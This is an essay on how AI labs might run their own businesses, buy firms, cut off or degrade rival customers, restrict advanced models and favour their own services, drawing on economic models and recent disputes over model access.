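| Software | Few | Useful | Almost none | High for critical systems | Minutes for tests, months for hidden flaws |
| Quantitative trading with the lab's own money | Few | Useful, and much of it is for sale | Little | No clients | Months to years |
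| Legal services | Strict | Clients' confidential files | Little | Essential | Hours for a citation, years for a contract |
| Drug development | Required for human trials and sales | Past experiments, including failures | A great deal | Essential with doctors and regulators | Weeks for binding, about 12 years for a drug |
| Retail | Few | Useful | A great deal | Moderate | Weeks to months |

Software is the easiest business for a lab to enter. The lab already employs programmers, and its agents can test much of their work immediately. A commenter on *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* expected labs to start there because their executives understand software but would need someone to explain the stages of a clinical trial. But a lab also needs customers. Constellation Software, which owns over a thousand specialised software businesses, keeps many customers for decades because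 replacing a critical system is unpleasant, so a lab could copy a bus company's scheduling software in a week and still not persuade the company to switch.

A lab could also trade in financial markets, and according to the same essay, many employees at AI companies used to work at trading firms. The main difficulty is telling skill from luck. If a strategy's average yearly profit equals the typical yearly variation in its profit, it takes about four years for the average to reach two standard errors, a common statistical threshold. If the average is four times the variation, it takes three months. A lab should therefore start with strategies that make many small, fairly reliable trades.

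Legal services are mostly closed to a lab acting alone. Most American states bar nonlawyers from owning law firms, although Arizona and England allow it. Clients also want someone to take responsibility for the advice, and flaws in a contract may not surface until a dispute years later. A lab can sell tools to law firms almost anywhere, so it has little reason to begin by fighting the ownership rules.

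An AI lab can enter drug development at the early stage, where Anthropic has started, because it can pay outside laboratories to do the experiments. The later stages require trial sites, factories and experience with regulators, all of which drugmakers already have.

Retail needs few licences, but it offers a lab little advantage because good locations and cheap supplies matter more than clever decisions about which products to sell. An agent can choose the stock but needs people to do the physical work, and Andon Labs' shop and café lost money even with human staff.

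Industries that are easy for a lab to enter are also easy for its competitors to enter, so a lab that writes a popular program may face ten copies within months. A lab with an approved drug or a large insurer would be much harder to displace, because competitors would also need the assets that make those industries hard to enter.

### Why landlords don't run the shops

One objection to lab-run businesses is that labs resemble shopping centres, which lease out their units instead of running the shops. The theories explain the landlord's choice quite well. If a shoe shop leaves, a bookshop can take the unit, so the landlord's asset is fairly generic and hold-up is limited. The shopkeeper's effort matters a great deal, which is a reason for the shopkeeper to own the business under Grossman and Hart's theory. A landlord who ran a hundred different shops would also be handling a mixture of unrelated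 transactions, which Coase thought would raise the cost of managing.

All of this applies to a lab with customers in a hundred industries, so the objection is a good reason to expect labs to sell access in most of them. But it doesn't rule out a supplier running the business in some cases. Coase noted that a department store can assign its floor space by management decision or let sellers bid for it. Stores have long used both methods, sometimes in the same building.

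A lab can use a model and sell access to it at the same time if it has enough computing power, whereas a landlord can't run a shop in a unit while leasing it out.

The commenter who raised the objection conceded that labs might be able to duplicate every advantage held by companies that rent AI. That depends on what a company would still contribute if the lab supplied its staff as well. A law firm would contribute its licence, its clients and someone to take the blame. A drugmaker would contribute trial sites and factories. A small software company might contribute only its customers, and a lab could win those with a better product. The objection is convincing for law and late-stage drug development, but fairly weak for simple software.

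Many leases also give the landlord a percentage of a shop's sales, so the landlord can share in its success without running it. A lab can do the same by charging fees tied to results. But a model's lead may last less than a year, while a good location stays scarce for decades, so a lab has more reason than a landlord to look for income that doesn't depend on renting out its model.

### Buying a firm and refitting it

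A lab that lacks licences, clients and experienced staff can buy a company that has them. *The Vertical AI Playbook* (Harrison and Segal, 2025), written for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, describes this as one of three routes for AI companies. The others are to sell software to existing businesses or build a new business from scratch.

Metropolis uses cameras to recognise cars and charge drivers for parking. It first tried to sell its system to parking operators, but they had long contracts and were slow to decide, so in 2022 it bought one, Premier Parking, which managed more than 600 garages. Metropolis installed its system across those garages, and their owners earned higher margins. In 2023 it raised $1.7 billion for further expansion. Metropolis isn't a frontier lab, but a lab could enter insurance the same way, by buying an insurer before its lead ran out, although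 insurance regulators would normally have to approve the purchase.

A lab that owns a business can order the staff to use an AI system, but it still has to make the system work. Harrison and Segal's claim that ownership removes the need to persuade customers and manage the change is therefore only partly right. They cite a finding that companies dropped 42% of their AI projects in 2024, up from 17% the year before. Slow sales can't explain the failure of projects that had already begun.

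A lab that buys a firm may also lose some of the firm's clients. An accounting firm's clients, for example, often trust a particular partner and may follow that partner to a competitor. Constellation avoids much of this problem by leaving the businesses it buys alone, but a lab couldn't do the same, because it would be buying the firm to change how it works.

The price a lab pays for a business also matters. Suppose an accounting firm has $10 million in annual revenue and $8 million in costs, and sells for $12 million, six times its profit. If agents cut its costs by a quarter, profit doubles to $4 million and the buyer recovers the purchase price in three years. But if competitors use similar agents and accounting fees fall by 15%, profit is only $2.5 million and the buyer needs almost five years. A lab could do better by buying the firm before releasing its model. Teece argues more generally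 that an inventor may be able to buy complementary assets cheaply before announcing the invention.

Thrasio, which bought brands that sold through Amazon, raised more than $3 billion and at its peak bought an average of three companies every two weeks. Sales of many of its products fell after the purchases, interest rates rose, and it filed for bankruptcy in February 2024. Thrasio was not an AI company, but a lab that borrowed to buy firms faster than it could refit them would face the same risk.

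A minority stake costs less, and Teece recommends one when an innovator needs a critical asset but is short of cash. The newsletter writer fullmetalresearcher, in *The Intelligence Layer*, speculates that labs will prefer such stakes in professional services, because building the operations themselves would take years and divert money from training models. The operating company gets early access to the lab's engineers and plans, and the lab gets part of the profit. OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings fits this description, though Thrive still decides which firms to buy and how much to change them.

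## Cutting off or degrading customers who become rivals

A lab that buys an insurer will probably still sell model access to other insurers, which are now its competitors. Because they depend on its model, the lab could make them less competitive by cutting off or degrading their access. Economists call restricting a rival's inputs in this way "foreclosure."

A lab's bluntest option is to refuse to supply a customer that has become a rival. It could also raise the rival's price, or keep the price the same but provide slower answers, lower usage limits or fewer features. It could also sell the rival an older model while its own competing business uses the newest one. A rival will notice a refusal or a price rise at once, but it may never learn why its answers have become slower, because a shortage of computing power can also force a lab to slow some customers down.

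### How a merger can lower prices

A merger between a lab and one of its customers can also be good for buyers. Suppose only one lab has a suitable model, only one insurer uses it to sell a certain kind of policy, and neither has any other costs. Demand for the policy is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number sold. If the lab charges the insurer w per policy, the insurer maximizes its profit by setting a price halfway between w and 100. Knowing this, the lab charges 50. The insurer then charges 75 and sells 25 policies. The lab earns 1,250 and the insurer 625, or 1,875 together.

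A single company that owned both would charge 50, sell 50 policies and earn 2,500. Buyers' surplus, the most they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay, would rise from about 313 to 1,250. The separate companies do worse because each adds a markup without counting the sales that the other loses, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

The companies can solve this problem without merging. The lab could charge a flat annual fee instead of a fee per policy. The insurer would then charge 50, and the two could divide the 2,500. Competition among insurers also helps, because it leaves them little room for a markup. Double marginalisation is therefore a good argument for a merger only if the insurer has few competitors and a flat fee is impractical.

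### Whether excluding rivals pays

Robert Bork and other members of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist usually gains nothing by shutting out its customers. According to the economist Salop, Bork thought there was only a "single monopoly profit" to earn, and that a merger would rarely change it.

In the insurance example, if many insurers sell the same policy, they compete until their price equals their cost. The lab charges them 50 per policy, they charge buyers 50, and the lab earns 2,500. It would earn the same if it drove out every insurer and sold the policies itself, or less if the insurers were better than the lab at selling insurance.

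This reasoning assumes that the lab has no competitors, that it can charge whatever it likes, and that its customers trust it to stick to the terms it offers. It also assumes that the insurers keep no profit of their own and that none of them could become a competing lab. Exclusion can be profitable if any of these assumptions is false.

A lab that negotiates privately, for example, may struggle to convince customers that it will keep to its terms. It could offer one insurer the right to sell 50 policies for a fee of up to 2,500. But it could then sell a second insurer the right to sell another 25, which would push the price per policy down to 25 and halve the first insurer's revenue. An insurer that expects this won't pay 2,500. If two insurers each expect the lab to deal privately with the other, the lab can collect only about 2,222 in total. If it owned one insurer and refused to supply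 the other, it would get the full 2,500. Riordan (2005), a review of the economics of vertical integration, calls this theory "restoring monopoly power".

Insurers also usually keep some profit, which gives a lab a reason to take their customers. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) describes how a company can gain power over prices by raising its rivals' costs. For example, a lab might earn $10 a year in access fees on each of a rival insurer's 1,000 policyholders and make $40 on each of its own. Cutting the rival off would cost the lab $10,000 in fees, so it would gain only if more than 250 of those policyholders moved to its insurer. Somewhat fewer would be enough if the rival had to raise its prices and the lab's insurer could then raise its own.

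Competition between labs makes the outcome less certain. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment* (Choi and Yi, 1996) re-examines a well-known model in which one supplier merges with a customer and stops supplying the others. The remaining supplier can then charge those customers more, because they have lost their alternative. But Choi and Yi note that this result breaks down if the merged company can't commit to a price, because it would be tempted to undercut the remaining supplier and win the customers back. The remaining supplier might also offer them a better deal, because the merged company no longer buys from it.

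A lab might also cut off a customer that could become a competing lab. A coding company with millions of users could learn enough to train its own model and then sell it to the lab's other customers. Delaying this might be worth more to the lab than the company's fees.

### When worse service pays

Slowing a rival down is less noticeable than refusing to supply it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models when a lab would give its own app better service than it gives rival apps.

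The model has one lab, which sells access and also runs an app, and a number of identical rivals whose apps depend on the lab's model. The quality of each app is

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

where q is the quality of the service the lab provides, e is the developer's own work on the app, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the lab's service matters.

The lab moves first. It sets the price of access, the service its own app will get and the service rivals will get. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter the market. Those that enter decide how much work to put into their apps and what to charge, and customers then choose an app. The lab gives its own app better service if

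α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η/q

The symbols mean the following:

- m is the lab's profit on each sale of its own app.
- s_U is the share of customers who choose the lab's app, and s is the share who choose any one rival.
- p is the fee that each rival pays for access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival enters.
- η is the percentage by which that probability rises when service to rivals improves by 1%.
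- q here is the quality of service that rivals get, between 0 and 1.

The left side is what the lab gains from its own app as it widens the gap in service, and the right side is the access fees it loses as rivals stay away.

As an illustration, suppose α = 0.6, m = 2, s_U = 0.3, s = 0.15, p = 0.5, ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.7. The left side is then 0.306. The lab favours its own app if η is 0.4, which makes the right side 0.229, but not if rivals react twice as strongly to bad service (η = 0.8), which makes the right side 0.457.

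This test covers unequal service, which isn't quite the same as sabotage. Of the 0.306, 0.252 comes from improving the lab's own app and only 0.054 from customers that rivals lose when their service gets worse. The 0.054 is much less than the 0.229 in access fees at stake, so at η = 0.4 taking rivals' customers wouldn't be enough reason to slow them down. The lab would do so only because good service is expensive to provide. Rivals suffer either way, and they have less reason to improve their apps when fewer customers will use them.

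Besanson also considers a lab that treats everyone equally at first, then lets its customers' service get worse once they have built their products around its model and would find it expensive to leave. Even an insurer that is satisfied with its service today might therefore want a contract that guarantees the same quality for several years.

The model has only one lab, but most customers can choose from several. Besanson acknowledges that software for switching between models weakens the incentive to discriminate. The model probably also exaggerates the incentive because each rival pays a flat fee, so the lab loses nothing when a rival that stays in the market loses customers. In reality, labs mostly bill by use, so a rival with fewer customers buys fewer tokens and pays the lab less. The model also assumes the lab keeps selling access, so it doesn't cover a complete refusal to sell.

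Besanson estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much better labs would serve their own products than rivals'. The estimated gap is about 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer apps. Anthropic's figure is low because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and API customers, so degrading their access would put much of its income at risk. Both the figures and their ranking are tentative, because they aren't based on measurements of actual service and Besanson chose several inputs by judgment.

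Besanson found no public evidence, as of April 2026, that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing coding tools. Developers complained that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A shortage of capacity or a change in what developers were asking for could have produced the same complaints. An auditor could investigate by sending identical requests through a lab's own app and its API for several months and comparing the speed, errors and limits. Besanson wants some labs to have a duty to serve rivals equally, with regulators running such tests as part of it.

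### When a lab's business can't use other models

Foreclosure can also harm competing labs. If a lab buys an insurer and makes it use only the lab's model, the other labs lose a customer. Xu and colleagues calculate how such a merger affects users and society as a whole.

In their model, the merged company saves the licence fee but can't use a competing lab's model. The competing lab enters in the second of two periods, when experience has already made the first lab's model cheaper to adapt.

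The table applies their formulas to the values in one of their illustrations. Total welfare is the three companies' combined profit plus the benefit to users, in arbitrary units.

| Cut in later adaptation costs from the merged company's experience | Joint profit of lab and customer, separate | Joint profit, merged | Total welfare, separate | Total welfare, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31 | 154 | 70 |
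| 48% | 43 | 46 | 154 | 139 |
| 61% | 50 | 56 | 145 | 203 |

If experience doesn't lower later costs, the merger hurts the two companies, and the total loss across everyone is much larger. If experience cuts later costs by 61%, the merger leaves almost everyone better off. The case in between is the most worrying because the lab and its customer gain from merging, but users and the competing lab lose more. A merger can therefore be profitable and still do more harm than good, even in a model where it removes a markup.

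For these results, Xu and colleagues assume that the two labs' AI models are equally capable and that the merged company can never use the newcomer's. When they let the company use the newcomer's model for some of its work, welfare is higher than under complete exclusivity. A lab that buys an insurer could do less harm by letting the insurer keep choosing its AI models. Their economic model also includes only one customer company, so it doesn't cover the effects on other insurers that still depend on the lab.

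### What labs' contracts allow

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings quotes narrower terms from Google and OpenAI, which forbid developing competing models rather than competing products in general.

If Anthropic opened an insurer, it could argue under its wording that another insurer's claims agent was a competing product. But in drug development, where Anthropic already competes with some of its customers, it has kept selling to them. Novo Nordisk signed up for Claude Science three months after Anthropic announced that it would look for drugs itself. Anthropic has had little reason to cut off these customers so far, since it is working on rare diseases and has no drug sales to protect.

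### Four disputes over access

The best-known disputes have involved coding tools and other labs. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Other providers could supply some Claude capacity, but not enough in time. Windsurf stopped offering the affected models directly to free users and cut the price of using Google's Gemini.

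Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought it would be strange for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also blamed a shortage of computing power for the cut in Windsurf's access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf later fell through, and by mid-July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

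Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models, and Anthropic said OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor while developing its own models. In both cases Anthropic was refusing to help a direct competitor build its main product, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat an insurer or a drugmaker.

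The fourth dispute was over Cursor. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor could keep OpenAI's existing models until then but would not get future ones, including Astra.

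OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor, and Musk had sued OpenAI. It is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

The cut-off never took effect. The investor Tunguz wrote as if OpenAI had carried it out on 12 November, but OpenAI extended the deadline that day. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*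 (2026) confirms the reversal. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, so OpenAI may have gained better terms by threatening the cut-off.

The threat was not very strong. Tunguz put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%. Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that, within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. This kind of response from a competing supplier makes foreclosure unprofitable.

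Anthropic's decision to keep supplying Cursor is harder to explain, because Cursor competes with Claude Code and Anthropic had cut off Windsurf when another lab was about to buy it. The analyst firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing power. In May Anthropic had agreed to use all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre, more than 300 megawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Most insurers have nothing a lab needs as much, so they couldn't count on the same treatment.

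In the Windsurf and Cursor disputes, the lab acted after a competing lab had bought the customer or seemed about to. Anthropic had supplied both tools while they competed with Claude Code. This suggests that labs have not usually stopped selling to a customer just because its product competes with theirs. That could change if a lab earned much more from its own business than from access fees, but no lab-run business is close to that size yet.

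### Restricted models

A lab can also limit its best model to a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but gave only about a dozen partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Mythos was far ahead of Opus on cybersecurity tests. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so there is a safety reason to let defenders use it first.

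Besanson treats restricting access to a more capable model as a separate kind of foreclosure and describes it with two numbers, the restricted model's lead over the one on general sale and the share of paying customers who can't use it. The lab's own product gains more as either number rises. This advantage can last longer than one based on faster service, because it continues until the lab releases the model or a competitor matches it.

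A restriction can still be good for society if it prevents enough harm. To separate safety measures from excuses, Besanson would require a lab to publish its reasons and its conditions for a wider release, and to admit everyone with a comparable need for the model, including competitors. Besanson says Glasswing met these requirements in April. Its partners included Google and Microsoft, which both compete with Anthropic. Anthropic later limited another model, Mythos 5, to Glasswing partners, according to Tunguz.

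Governments have also imposed some restrictions. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tunguz writes that Fable was unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A foreign company that lost access in June had the same problem as one that a lab had cut off to protect its own business, but the government had made the decision.

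A restriction would be harder to judge in an industry where the lab runs a business. For example, a lab might keep a strong biology model from drugmakers because the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, while using it in its own drug programme. Even if the danger were real, the lab would gain a large commercial advantage. One useful test would be whether the lab lets drugmakers use the model under the same safeguards it applies to its own scientists. If it refuses without a good reason, safety is probably not its only reason for the restriction.

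### Where a customer could go instead

Three labs dominate sales to businesses. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Their models were similar enough in early 2026 that a coding company could replace one with another. But all three also sell their own applications and could refuse the same customer. US antitrust law often wouldn't stop them, because it rarely requires a company to supply a rival.

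Open models offer more protection, because no lab can cut off, slow down or watch a company that runs one on its own computers. Cutting off competitors is also expensive for a lab when they can switch to another model, even a slightly weaker one. In the earlier Cournot example, the lab earned 344 if it kept supplying its competitors and 178 if it cut them off.

Many companies already build on open models. Xu and colleagues report that by August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This suggests that plenty of people know how to adapt the models, though it doesn't show how many insurers or drugmakers use them.

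The supply of open models is not guaranteed. Meta let anyone download its Llama models through 2025, but not Muse Spark, which it introduced in 2026. The Chinese lab Z.ai released a smaller model in August 2026 with almost no conditions. Two days later it released its best model under a licence that requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review first. This wouldn't stop an insurer from running the model itself. The chipmaker Nvidia, however, has committed $26 billion over five years to developing open models, partly so that its customers don't all depend on a few closed labs.

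A good alternative is of limited use if the customer can't switch to it in time. Windsurf had other models available but still had to reduce its service because it had only a few days to find replacement capacity. Cursor had 76 days' notice, which may be plenty for a coding tool that already lets users choose between models, but an insurer might need longer to test a new claims agent on old cases and satisfy its regulator. European rules on changing cloud suppliers wouldn't help much, because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

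An insurer can reduce this risk by keeping a second model ready and sending it some claims. This adds testing and staff costs, but it would make sense for an insurer whose supplier has just bought a competitor. A contract with six months' notice might be cheaper, if the supplier will agree to one.

Open models protect drugmakers less than they protect insurers. An insurer that uses a model six months behind the best one can catch up later, but a lab may patent the antibody a drugmaker is looking for before the drugmaker finds it. If labs start withholding models to help their own businesses, drug discovery is therefore one of the likelier places for it to happen.

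## Favouring one's own business and learning from customers

A lab that owns an insurer can favour it without changing rival insurers' access to the lab's models. If people ask the lab's chatbot which insurer to choose, the lab can have it recommend the lab's own. Economists call this self-preferencing, which means a platform treats its own offers better than rivals' offers on the same platform. Unlike foreclosure, self-preferencing doesn't make rivals' products worse, but fewer customers find them.

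By supplying other companies, a lab can also learn which of their businesses are worth copying. *Insider Imitation* (Madsen and Vellodi, 2022) studies platforms that use private sales data to decide which of their sellers' products to imitate. App developers call a similar practice "Sherlocking". The name comes from Apple's search app Sherlock, to which Apple added the functions of Watson, an outside developer's app.

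Most of the evidence on both practices comes from Amazon, Apple and Google, which run marketplaces and also sell on them.

### What Amazon chose to copy

*Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It preferred products with higher prices, stronger sales and better reviews. It tended to avoid products whose sellers had to answer a lot of customers' questions, perhaps because it would have had to take over that work.

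Zhu and Liu then compared each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had not entered. Prices were about the same, but buyers saved an average of $1.84 on shipping, and the products Amazon entered sold better. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to drop the product. Affected sellers also lost interest in growing on the platform, and cut the total number of products they offered there by about 24% relative to other sellers.

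This pattern fits insider imitation but doesn't prove it. Any sensible retailer would stock popular, well-reviewed products, and Amazon's reviews and sales rankings are public. Zhu and Liu concede that they could not observe how Amazon decided. They also cite a journalist's interviews with current and former Amazon executives, which are more direct evidence that the company learned from its sellers.

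### Whether copying discourages innovation

Google's release of Google Photos in 2015 seems to have encouraged other developers to update their photography apps. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,620 Android apps and compared photography apps with similar apps that Google's entry did not affect. The photography apps became 9.6% more likely to get a major update. Foerderer and colleagues think that Google drew users' attention to photography apps in general, which increased demand for other developers' apps. They found less evidence that developers were racing to keep up with Google.

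Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, found nearly the opposite when they studied the threat of entry. Google and Apple often follow each other into new kinds of app, so when Apple released one for the iPhone, Android developers had reason to expect Google to do the same. Wen and Zhu looked at three cases: flashlights, podcasts, and a feature called Guided Access. Developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They also updated their other apps 4% more and released 3–10% more new ones. However, developers whose threatened apps were popular increased innovation on them by 7.8%.

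Both results could be right, because a launch by Google attracts users to the whole category and a threatened launch doesn't. Developers may also have given up on a category before Google arrived, in which case a study that starts at the launch would miss them. Fewer updates aren't always a loss. Wen and Zhu point out that many of the threatened apps already had similar features, so some of the abandoned work would have been duplication.

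*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) covers far more cases. It examines 22 times Apple entered an app market between 2016 and 2021, using similar apps in Google's store for comparison. On average, Apple's entry reduced the number of new apps from other developers by about 22%, but existing apps did not leave any faster. Some developers began charging for apps that had been free, even though Apple's version was free. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points when Apple built a function into the iPhone's operating system, but hardly changed when it released a separate app. Many markets showed no effect.

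The fall in new apps matters most for a lab's customers. Studies of updates count only apps that exist, so they miss the start-ups that nobody founded. Leyden's distinction between built-in functions and separate apps probably applies to labs too. A lab would put more pressure on its customers by adding a feature to a chatbot their clients already use than by launching a separate product.

### What buyers lose from biased rankings

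*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) examines how Amazon ranks its own brands. The researchers recruited 184 frequent shoppers to install a browser extension, which recorded 3,019 searches and 228,281 results. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search, partly because they were cheaper and had more reviews. After Farronato and colleagues accounted for such differences, the advantage was just under four places. Sponsored listings had an advantage of about six and a half places, so the advantage of being an Amazon brand was almost 60% as large. Other versions of the test gave figures as low as 30%.

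*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* uses a much larger dataset, with more than 8 million results from 22 Amazon sites, and finds a bigger advantage, 24 places. But it adjusts only for basic product characteristics, so more of that advantage could reflect quality. Farronato and colleagues had better information but couldn't see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and those rates might justify some of the ranking.

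An unbiased ranking is hard to define because a platform's own product is sometimes the best one. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if a different order could have helped either buyers or sellers without hurting the other group. By this standard, Amazon can put its own batteries first without bias if shoppers prefer them.

A later experiment suggests that many do. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) used their extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers. Those shoppers bought similar products with fewer reviews and didn't search harder or turn to other websites. From these choices, the researchers estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce buyers' surplus by 5.5% in the categories they studied. Other sellers' higher prices accounted for about a tenth of that loss. Just moving the brands down the page also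 made buyers slightly worse off, because some shoppers liked them and had found them quickly.

The experiment lasted about eight weeks, which was too short to show much about products that outside sellers might never develop. (Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after finishing the research.) The studies of Amazon's buyers and Apple's developers don't contradict each other, because self-preferencing can be harmless to shoppers in the short term and still reduce their choice of products later.

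### When a ban makes things worse

Lawmakers could bar a platform from selling in its own marketplace. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) finds that such a ban can hurt buyers, even if the platform copies its sellers' products and favours its own, because the platform's product limits what other sellers can charge.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a specialist's product and up to $80 for the platform's version, which costs $60. The specialist can charge at most $80, because above that price the buyer does better with the platform's version. If a law removes that version and nobody else sells anything similar, the specialist can charge $100, and the buyer loses the $20 gain. Hiding the specialist also hurts the buyer, because the platform could then charge $80 for its own version, leaving the buyer with no gain and an inferior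 product.

In the most realistic cases, Hagiu and colleagues favour rules against steering buyers and imitating products over a ban on the platform selling its own. A rule against steering keeps the specialist visible and the platform's version on sale, and a rule against imitation gives the specialist a reason to develop something better. They assume that some outside seller has a better product than the platform, and that buyers who discover it on the platform can then buy it elsewhere. Because buyers can go elsewhere, the platform has an extra reason to hide that seller. The comparison also depends on a regulator being able to detect steering and imitation, which is harder than checking whether a company sells insurance.

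Even a narrow rule against self-preferencing can backfire. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* that a platform may favour its own products partly to keep too many sellers from entering. If a rule prevents this, the platform may raise its commission instead and deter more sellers than before. A lab barred from favouring its own businesses could similarly raise its token prices.

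Madsen and Vellodi study the effect of banning a platform from using its sellers' data while still letting it sell its own products. In their model, an inventor pays to develop a product without knowing how much demand there will be. Once the product is on sale, the platform sees the demand and can pay to copy the product. Because the platform also earns money from inventors' sales, it doesn't want to deter them all, so it commits in advance to a policy on copying. Its best policy is to immediately copy any product whose demand is above a certain level and never copy the others.

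If the platform is banned from using the data, it can still copy products, but it has to choose them blindly. Whether the ban helps inventors depends on how often products become huge hits. Suppose copying a product costs the platform $1 million and earns it 30% of the product's value, while the inventor loses 60% of that value.

| Value of the product copied | Platform's gain | Inventor's loss | Platform's gain per dollar the inventor loses |
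|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | $12 million | 42 cents |
| $5 million (the average) | $0.5 million | $3 million | 17 cents |
| $4 million | $0.2 million | $2.4 million | 8 cents |

In a market with a few huge hits, a platform with data might copy only products worth $20 million or more. If a ban stops it from using the data, it copies average products and earns much less for each dollar by which copying reduces inventors' expected profits. It therefore copies less, and innovation rises. In a market where most products do moderately well, a platform with data might copy everything worth over $4 million. Under the ban, copying a product at random is more worthwhile than copying one worth just over $4 million, so the platform copies more and innovation falls. The ban also makes each inventor less profitable to the platform, which gives it less reason to limit its copying.

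These results assume that the platform keeps its promises, doesn't change its fees and would profit on average from copying blindly. Madsen and Vellodi also consider a "data patent", which keeps the data from the platform for a fixed period. A long enough patent always encourages more innovation than a permanent ban. The published version, Madsen and Vellodi (2025), concludes more generally that regulators can improve on an outright ban by controlling which data platforms receive and when.

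### The assistant as a shop window

The largest labs run chatbots that people ask where to buy things, so these labs have a place to rank their own businesses above competitors. A lab that only sells model access does not. For example, an insurer's customers visit the insurer's own website, and they may not know which model runs its claims agent.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that OpenAI made this part of its business more formal in November 2026. With Businesses in ChatGPT, a company can claim a verified profile and update its prices and stock. It can also see how often ChatGPT mentions it, how many users click through to its website and which topics come up in those conversations. Some American companies can run a Business Agent that talks to customers inside ChatGPT, in a labelled chat separate from ChatGPT's own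 answers. They can also pay to advertise that agent. OpenAI says that paying doesn't change how often ChatGPT recommends a business.

That promise covers advertisers, but it leaves open how ChatGPT would treat a business that OpenAI owned. The closest case today is OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings, whose accounting firms could come up when a user asks ChatGPT for an accountant. There is no evidence that ChatGPT favours them. If it did, OpenAI would receive only part of the resulting profit, whereas it would receive all of it if it wholly owned the accounting firm.

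Besanson models an assistant that passes users' requests to its owner's services or to competing ones. In the model, the owner biases the assistant more when it profits more from its own service, when users are less attentive, and when it is harder to observe how the assistant chooses. An assistant probably gives a lab more room for bias than a page of search results gives Amazon. Amazon returned an average of 76 results per search in the browser study, so a patient shopper can usually still find a product that drops four places. A chatbot might name only three insurers, and the user wouldn't see one that it had moved down to seventh place.

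Companies don't always use this power. Microsoft could have kept its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, but in March 2026 it let users choose Claude in much of the product. Besanson attributes this to competition and regulatory scrutiny. Microsoft had also invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial interest in offering Claude.

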